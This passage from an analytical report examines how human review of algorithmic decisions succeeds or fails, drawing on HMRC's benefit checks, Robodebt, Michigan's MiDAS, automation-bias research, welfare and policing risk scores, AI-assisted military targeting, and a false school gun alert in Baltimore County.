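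The check was also cheap. If it takes 15 minutes and staff time costs £30 an hour, looking up 23,794 people costs about £180,000. With savings forecast at £128 million for the year, each month of delay would lose more than £10 million. A forecast like this could lead an agency to start without its trained staff, but the auditors don't report that anyone at the workshop made this argument. HMRC told them the main reason was staffing.

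### Repairs, and a target that remains

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and more than 5,000 in the week of 20 October. Around the middle of October, it realised from telephone calls and complaints by MPs that something was wrong. It still opened about 40% of all the enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October.

HMRC then moved fairly quickly. By the end of October it had stopped opening enquiries and taught the temporary staff a simpler version of the PAYE check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored payments to everyone who passed. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, or about £63 each. HMRC presents this low figure as a good sign, but it had also handled more than 22,500 telephone calls about the rollout,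 and few people make a formal claim for such a small sum.

When HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the beginning and now gave families a month's notice. It also added ferry and train records, removed people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and shortened the form. A separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, and 100 a week from late April.

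The National Audit Office wrote that HMRC should keep using the data and "should not be deterred by this experience". That is reasonable, since in the first rollout HMRC found and confirmed about 9,000 ineligible claims. It also recommended that if HMRC can't get the staff it planned for, HMRC should reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to go ahead.

HMRC assumed in its five-year forecast that it would find about 75,000 ineligible claims by spring 2030. It still expected broadly the same savings, although it planned to revise the estimate in autumn 2026. Finding the remaining 65,500 in four years would take roughly 500 to 800 enquiries a week, five to eight times the rate of last April. HMRC says it will expand only as its checks prove reliable. If trained staff are scarce again, it will have to choose between keeping that promise and meeting the forecast.

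### Robodebt: a forecast that left no room for review

The link between savings and missing checks is much clearer in Australia. Until 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, compared what recipients had declared with what employers had told the tax office. Each year it selected the 20,000 or so most suspicious cases. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

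In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of this was to come from a new scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, that would examine 866,857 old discrepancies. Officers reviewing 20,000 a year would have needed 43 years, so the forecast could come true only if they stopped reviewing most cases. The royal commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), described taking people out of the process as "critical to achieving the predicted savings".

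#### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. When a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy online, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income during that time. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 (a simplified rule), it calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty of A$585, although she owes nothing.

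The department had good reason to expect such errors. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Averaging almost never gave the right amount, though this doesn't mean that 95% of the people owed nothing.

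Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that the government would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing that proposal. It made a similar finding about a second official for misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including the minister at the time, Scott Morrison.

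#### Twenty thousand letters a week

From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, the same number as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients got in touch. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the new system.

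Some people challenged their debts at a tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department complied with those rulings and didn't appeal, but it went on averaging for everybody else. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. Officials misled the ombudsman, who reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers quoted the report for years. The government didn't stop basing debts solely on averaging until November 2019, shortly before it settled a court case with a declaration that such a debt was invalid.

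The savings were smaller than expected. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions. The department had also assumed that the unexamined discrepancies would be worth pursuing, although officers had already dealt with the 20,000 most promising cases in each year.

#### What it cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the royal commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives the cost as A$565.2 million. The lower figure is probably net of what the scheme saved. If so, the real savings were about A$406 million, less than a quarter of the forecast for the whole package.

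According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people also received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. Legal and administrative costs bring the new settlement to A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). About 125,000 people will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each.

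The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two rounds of compensation add up to almost exactly that sum, so most of it is probably money the government should never have demanded rather than new spending.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they needed a change in the law. It also recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind forecast savings and give them to the finance department to test. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out these budget reforms. The reforms would probably have exposed Robodebt's averaging, but they would have been less useful at HMRC, where the forecast was based on a pilot that included the check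 and staff later removed the check.

### Michigan: automatic fraud findings and a growing fund

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its fraud software, MiDAS, in October 2013. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software made a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a person who had received $1,000 too much could owe $5,000. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

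MiDAS also averaged a worker's wages over the whole quarter, then flagged the worker as dishonest for reporting no wages in the weeks without a job.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, a few months after claimants and a trade union sued. It later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the employees helped.

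The penalties went into a state fund, whose balance rose from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in late 2016. Legislators then voted to take $10 million from it to help balance the state's budget. The state profited from unreviewed accusations, but that doesn't show that officials removed the review in order to profit. Nor does the timing fit well with money being a motive for leaving the software alone, since the vote came more than a year after the automatic findings had ended and the rise in the balance is measured from two years before they began.

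The state refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay another $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare scandal

In 2013, after gangs had defrauded the Dutch allowance system, ministers paid for more fraud work on the understanding that the recovered money would cover its cost. The tax administration used software to score childcare allowance applications by risk, and officials examined those with high scores, often without knowing why the scores were high. If a parent had missed a signature or a small payment, officials could reclaim the allowance for the entire year, which might be tens of thousands of euros. A team that has to cover its own cost has an obvious reason to reclaim the full amount rather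 than a few hundred euros. The incentive was not the only cause, because parliament had passed a strict law and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of it until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### What the four cases have in common

| | When officials counted the money | Who removed the check | Who could object | What restored it |
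|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC | October 2024, before the pilot ended | Working-level staff, in May 2025 | Families by telephone, MPs, the press | HMRC, within weeks of noticing the problem |
| Robodebt | May 2015, before the rollout | The officials who designed the scheme | Recipients, tribunals, the ombudsman | A court case, in 2019 |
| Michigan | As the penalties came in | The agency, when it set up the software | Claimants who saw the notice in time | The agency, in 2015, during a lawsuit |
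| Netherlands | 2013, when ministers funded the fraud work | Nobody, as officials still examined flagged files | Parents, who mostly lost in court | A change of mind by the highest court, in 2019 |

HMRC repaired its process in weeks, while Australia took almost three years from the first wave of public complaints. One reason is that British families only had to show that they lived in Britain, which many could do by phone. Australians had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

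HMRC could also restore the payroll check with little financial loss, because the check mostly clears families who are entitled to the benefit. In Australia, a proper check would have shown that much of the forecast money did not exist, and admitting this would have meant finding the missing sum elsewhere in the budget. A check is probably most at risk when it threatens the forecast. Managers who only need to save staff time have much less reason to resist restoring it.

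The Australian, Michigan and British systems also treated a failure to reply as evidence. People who didn't reply got a debt, a fraud finding or the end of their benefit. This makes a savings forecast easier to meet, because an unanswered letter counts as a saving whether the person is guilty, has moved house or can't face a form with 73 questions. A finance ministry could correct for this by not counting savings from people who never replied until staff have confirmed each case from another source.

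Requiring an official's approval would not have been enough in Britain or the Netherlands, because officials there were already making the decisions but lacked either the relevant information or a rule that let them act on it. These cases support the position that controls must bind the institution, including controls on what evidence staff must have before they stop a payment and when a treasury may count the savings.

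### How to tell budget pressure from poor management

Robodebt is convincing evidence that a savings forecast can lead an agency to drop human review, because the forecast savings were impossible to achieve with it. HMRC's case is not convincing evidence of this, because staff arriving late, nobody being in charge and the Home Office searching the wrong years can all happen on a project with no savings target. The search period is especially hard to attribute to the budget, since nobody chose it. HMRC also accepted weaker proof of eligibility in October, which probably reduced its savings.

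On the other hand, HMRC went from 268 new enquiries a week to 5,240 in six weeks, using temporary staff and without its main safeguard. It could have kept to a few hundred a week until the experienced staff arrived. Somebody wanted the numbers to rise, plausibly because of a forecast of 20,475 ineligible claims by the following spring.

Records from the May 2025 workshop, and from whoever set the timetable, would help show whether budget pressure played a part. It did if officials compared the cost of waiting with the forecast, or if a manager refused a later start because of the forecast. If the people at the workshop had never seen the forecast, it could have influenced them only through the deadline.

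A comparison of many projects would be more informative than any one set of minutes. The board that oversees British data sharing now asks public bodies every year whether they have changed their procedures. Researchers could test whether projects more often dropped or postponed a check after their pilot when the Treasury had already counted their savings. They would have to compare projects of similar size, because large ones get more attention from the Treasury and are harder to manage. The board considers major changes uncommon, so Britain alone may not have enough cases.

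Managers who change procedures carelessly should add useless steps about as often as they remove useful ones. If agencies with a savings forecast to meet nearly always make changes that stop more payments sooner, carelessness is a poor explanation.

A treasury could also run an experiment in which it counts savings in advance, as it does now, for a random half of its new fraud projects. For the other half, it would pay for the staff but count no savings until the appeals were over. If the projects with delayed counting kept more of their checks, changing the date on which savings enter the budget would be a very cheap remedy. If both groups lost checks equally often, the treasury would do better to focus on having trained staff in place before a project starts.

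## Whether reviewers catch wrong alerts

HMRC's payroll check worked because wages from a British employer are good evidence that someone lives in Britain. Many reviewers don't have such useful evidence, and those who do may not check it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people check a machine's output, and a few public bodies have records of how their own staff did it.

### Measuring a reviewer

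Signal detection theory describes a reviewer by the share of right alerts they approve and the share of wrong alerts they approve.

In the earlier example, an agency screened a million people and got 990 right alerts and 9,990 wrong ones. A reviewer who approves 90% of the right alerts and 20% of the wrong ones raises precision from 9% to 31% but rejects 99 true cases. A reviewer who approves 95% of all alerts, right or wrong, leaves precision at 9% and still rejects about 50 true cases.

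The general rule is short:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of right alerts approved ÷ share of wrong alerts approved)

The agency gets about one right alert for every ten wrong ones. For half of its actions to be right, its reviewers have to be about ten times as likely to approve a right alert as a wrong one.

Reviewers can also raise precision by becoming stricter, without getting any better at the job. In the usual model, each alert strikes the reviewer as more or less convincing, and the reviewer approves everything above some cut-off. Right alerts are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. Skill is the distance between the groups, and strictness is where the reviewer puts the cut-off. The last two rows of this table describe reviewers with equal skill:

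| | Right alerts approved | Wrong alerts approved | Precision | True cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 0 |
| Approves 95% of everything | 940 | 9,490 | 9% | 50 |
| Approves 90% of right and 20% of wrong | 891 | 1,998 | 31% | 99 |
| Approves 68% of right and 5% of wrong | 677 | 500 | 58% | 313 |

A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of good review. The reviewer in the third row rejects 74% of all alerts, but someone who rejected 74% at random would leave precision at 9%. So we can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the European staff who rejected about four in five passenger matches rejected the incorrect ones. To measure both rates, an agency has to check whether the rejected alerts were correct as well as the approved ones, and agencies rarely do.

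### Automation bias in cockpits and at West Point

The classic demonstration of automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that flagged events needing a response. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with it responded to only 59% of the events it missed. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were reliable.

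A recent experiment found much less of this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

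In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust is the more common mistake, which would mean that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the number of trials behind that figure is about what it would be if everyone who got AI advice in those rounds were counted, including participants who had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change. The 45% therefore probably overstates distrust by a lot.

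Distrust of an automated system can still lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

The cadets may have done better because they had more training in AI and in making decisions under pressure, but they were also a selected group, and they took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. One difference does seem to reflect skill. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

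A 12-minute survey covering ten aircraft is also very different from a year of reviewing alerts. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, by the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026), describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the answers were later wrong. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these mistakes with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. So when an agency improves its software, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

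### Alert fatigue and rare targets

When most alerts are wrong, people tend to stop responding to them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a task to do while alarms went off. A quarter, half or three quarters of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine.

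This is understandable, but it is a terrible policy if the alarms all look alike. A reviewer who treated the agency's alerts this way, and couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, would approve 9% of them and miss about 900 of the 990 true cases.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 clinicians who received computer reminders about patients' care. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders lowered acceptance further, but a heavy workload by itself did not. This suggests that a police force or benefit office might do more good by removing duplicate alerts than by reducing staff workloads.

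People also miss things because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Either right or wrong alerts can be the rare ones. Only 9% of the imaginary agency's alerts are right, so its reviewers risk dismissing true cases. At London's Metropolitan Police, only about one face recognition alert in 200 is false, so an officer could approve every alert and be right about 99.5% of the time. The laboratory's miss rates don't carry over directly, because an officer compares one face with one photograph and can ask the person's name. But reviewers of a very accurate system get little practice at finding errors.

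### The child-welfare staff who saw faulty scores

Green cites the Allegheny County study as an exception to his argument. The study was possible because a software fault created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's records. Above a certain risk level, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the report. But the software sometimes read zeros in place of the real data and displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the corrected scores with the staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

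The staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They also chose well which cases to send on, since social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

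Staff were much worse at noticing scores that were too high, which is the mistake a reviewer of alerts has to catch. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those the fault had mislabelled. If only a small share of the labels were wrong, staff were about 1.2 times as likely to approve a correct label as a wrong one. At that ratio, reviewers would raise the imaginary agency's precision from 9% to between 10% and 11%.

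That comparison is a bit unfair to the reviewers. A wrong label meant that the score was too high, and a family that should have scored 17 might well have needed a visit anyway. Refusing also took more effort than agreeing, because only refusals went to a supervisor. Still, the study mostly shows that reviewers catch cases the software underrates, though people often cite it as proof that they catch the software's errors in general. That ability doesn't help an agency whose staff see only the alerts.

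De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well because they heard the call themselves, could open records with the correct data, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the score existed. The study could not test these explanations separately. Nobody knows whether staff who have always worked with a score would do as well.

### Offices where staff almost never disagree

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% of people landed in a group for which the centres had little to offer. Clerks could overrule the software, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was mainly because they lacked time to consider each case, but they also feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later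 questioned a change.

Job centre staff overrode the software in only 1% of cases, even though the job centres didn't think it was right 99% of the time. In an official evaluation, 80% of them wanted the system changed and 44% found it useless in their daily work.

The 1% may understate the clerks' influence. They also had to fit people's answers to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, and a clerk who knew the system could presumably influence the result by choosing certain options. The constitutional court ruled against the scoring on the narrower ground that parliament should have decided what data it used, and the government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

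Spain's police have a similar record in more dangerous cases. When a woman reports domestic violence, officers ask her a series of questions, and a program called VioGén turns her answers into a risk level that affects how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level by hand. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases and concluded that the algorithm in effect made the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so it may be old, although officials were still giving it to the New York Times ten years later.

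Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early days, told ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in professionals' judgements. He wants police to use both the tool and professional judgement.

A 95% agreement rate does not show whether officers think about the score, because it could come from officers who never do or from officers who think hard about a score that is right 19 times in 20. The outcomes are more worrying. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, 14% of women whom VioGén rated at low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those it rated negligible. In a judicial review of 98 killings, the newspaper found that 55 of the women had one of those two ratings.

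We can't tell from the 55 deaths how many a more sceptical officer could have prevented. If most women get a low rating, many of the victims will have had one too, even if the ratings are good. A more informative study would compare women whose level an officer raised with women who had the same score and whose level was left unchanged. If the first group suffered more violence, the officers were seeing something that the program missed, although extra protection would hide part of the difference. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that Spain announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, after questions about how well it worked.

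### Advice that reviewers knew was biased

Warning reviewers about a flaw may not be enough. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Their pay depended partly on how the applicants they chose had performed. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

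Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found that participants followed a biased program as readily as a fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair program showed no preference, and those who used the biased program favoured men.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in the Commission's own summary that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". That seems right, but the participants often went against the program's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, though they would mostly have earned more by following it. A program can evidently skew the results for a whole group even when the people using it ignore most of its recommendations. The participants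 also had little basis for correcting the program, because they had the same facts it did and could not meet the applicants or look anything up.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports more encouraging results from the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second of three experiments, with 904 people, participants followed a negative prediction more readily if the teacher belonged to an often-stereotyped ethnic minority. The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. The researchers ran it soon after the Dutch childcare scandal, which may have made the civil servants more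 cautious, and nobody knows how long such caution lasts.

People who trust an algorithm no more than they trust an expert may still miss its mistakes, because they can trust both too much.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is an extreme example of how volume limits review. In the first 24 hours the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (Georgia Tech, 2026) quotes the same first-day figure from the Washington Post.

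A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people share the work and planners can prepare targets long before a war. The military has not published how long anyone spent on each one.

The number of staff matters as much as the time available. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an American army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If each team had one day to check 1,000 targets and everyone worked a 12-hour shift, the team of 2,000 could spend 24 hours of staff time on each target, while the team of 20 could spend a little over 14 minutes. Such a system is meant to cut staff time, but it also removes people who might have noticed a mistake.

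Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as designed, and that the humans behind it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and reportedly killed more than 120 children. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed and the military's intelligence record of it was out of date. An analyst could have studied that record for a week and still approved the target, because catching the error required a recent picture of the site.

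Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Both replies may be accurate, but knowing that a human made the final decision is not very reassuring without knowing what that person could see.

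The US military has not officially accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new checks could help a great deal if they compare old records with fresh images, but they will repeat the same mistakes faster if they rely on the same old records.

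### What useful review needs

Time is the easiest condition to measure. Baltimore's 24 seconds per ticket was too little, and the Polish clerks said they accepted nearly everything because they lacked time. But the Minab case suggests that time helps little without independent information, meaning relevant facts that the software did not use or got wrong. The Allegheny staff had such information in the phone call and the correct records. In the Angela Lipps case, Vagle points out that an ordinary investigation before the arrest would have turned up her alibi.

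*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen results when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. People are presumably better at fewer tasks now, so a reviewer's value increasingly depends on access to facts that the software doesn't have.

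Reviewers also need skill, which agencies can lose without noticing. HMRC judged its temporary staff unable to do the payroll check, and the next generation of hotline workers in Allegheny may never have decided a case without a score. Explanations from the software are a poor substitute for this skill. Spatola cites research finding that they reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided.

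Reviewers also need the authority to reject an alert, and rejecting one must not bring them more work or trouble than approving it. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on software that advises officials, reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and are less prone to automation bias. Yet fear of being called to account made Polish clerks agree with the computer, probably because they expected trouble only for disagreeing. An agency can fix this by requiring a reason for approvals as well as rejections and having supervisors check a random sample of both.

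Reviewers may have a written right to overrule alerts but not feel free to use it. In interviews with 13 of the European professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice about when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Without that feedback, reviewers can't improve with experience.

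### A trial that would settle it

Almost all the evidence above comes from artificial tasks or from the records of offices where nobody deliberately varied the conditions. A benefit agency could produce better evidence, because its decisions can wait and it can usually find out afterwards who was entitled to the money.

The agency would randomly assign each alert to one of eight kinds of review, covering every combination of three conditions. Reviewers would have two minutes for half the cases and fifteen for the rest. Half the cases would include independent records, and half only the software's summary. In half, the reviewer would have to justify either answer, and in the rest only a rejection. Comparing the eight groups would show which condition matters most and whether more time helps reviewers who see only the software's summary. Payments would continue throughout, so no family would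 lose money because of its assigned group.

A separate team, which would not know what the reviewers had decided, would then check whether the alerts in a random sample, including rejected ones, were right. These checks would be the expensive part of the work. To distinguish reviewers who approve 20% of wrong alerts from reviewers who approve 15%, the team would need about 900 wrong alerts in each group being compared. Right alerts are scarcer. At a precision of 9%, 5,000 alerts would include about 450 right ones, enough to estimate the percentage of right alerts that reviewers approve to within about 3 percentage points.

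The trial should run for at least a year, because reliance and fatigue take time to develop. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. The agency could do this by planting alerts it knows are wrong, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. The planted alerts would have to resemble the software's real mistakes and be few enough that wrong alerts remained rare.

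## Whether a reviewer's decision controls what happens next: schools, face matches and plate readers

In October 2025, reviewers in a school district near Baltimore cancelled a false gun alert in two minutes, but armed police still handcuffed four teenagers because of it. The reviewers had no control over the other people who had received the alert. Face recognition and plate readers raise the same problem when an officer treats an unchecked match as confirmed or assumes that a colleague has already checked it.

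### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Baltimore County's schools use software from the company Omnilert to search security camera footage for objects that look like guns. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes two rounds of human review. Omnilert's staff look at what the software has flagged and forward anything that might be a gun to the district's safety staff, who either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it.

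On the evening of 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Omnilert's software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the lawsuit the students later filed, and the company's reviewers passed the alert on.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, the cancellation closed the alert.

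At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The students say that at least six police cars came and that officers drew guns, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket by then, and that the police found nothing else. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report on the lawsuit, one officer muttered "stupid AI cameras" and another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

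### Why the cancellation stopped nobody

Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Only three people reviewed it for the district. The district says it sends alerts to other staff "for awareness", but a principal who hears of a possible gun will want to act.

The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated, found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the later text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators about trying to reach the safety staff and not noticing the cancellation until after police had cleared the grounds.

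The doubt about the object also failed to reach the patrol officers. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a post on a compliance blog, reports that the principal's text to the school officer described the object as "maybe not" a gun. The patrol officers heard that somebody had a weapon. They had little reason to ask whether a camera had prompted the report, and the lawsuit alleges that none of them had seen the footage. It also alleges that none of the officers who knew about the cancellation stepped in, although the first officer arrived 17 minutes after it.

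Principals may also have received too few alerts to learn the procedure by using it. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. If the total was 3,000, the district's 165 schools averaged about 18 each in two years, or one every six weeks.

### What the inspector general found, and what the district changed

The inspector general reported in November 2025 that weak procedures had allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to the police as if they were live threats. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on but supplied no attendance logs to prove it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

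The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider a person's race or sex. Allen's family, who are Black, don't accept this. The inspector general's reasoning is incomplete, because software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for instance if it often fails to distinguish a dark hand from a dark object in poor light. Counting false alerts by group would be a better test.

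Citing the inspector general, the lawsuit claims that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews reports more narrowly that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts showed replica weapons or other objects that deserved a look. Together, these figures mean police were needed for fewer than 4 in every 10,000 objects the software flagged. People rejected nearly all the others, and this part of the system worked well.

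Omnilert apologised to the students but defended its process. In a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), it said it sends anything that could be a gun to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The company has reason to worry about missed guns. In January 2025 a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also had the software. An injured student is suing Omnilert over its alleged failure to detect the gun.

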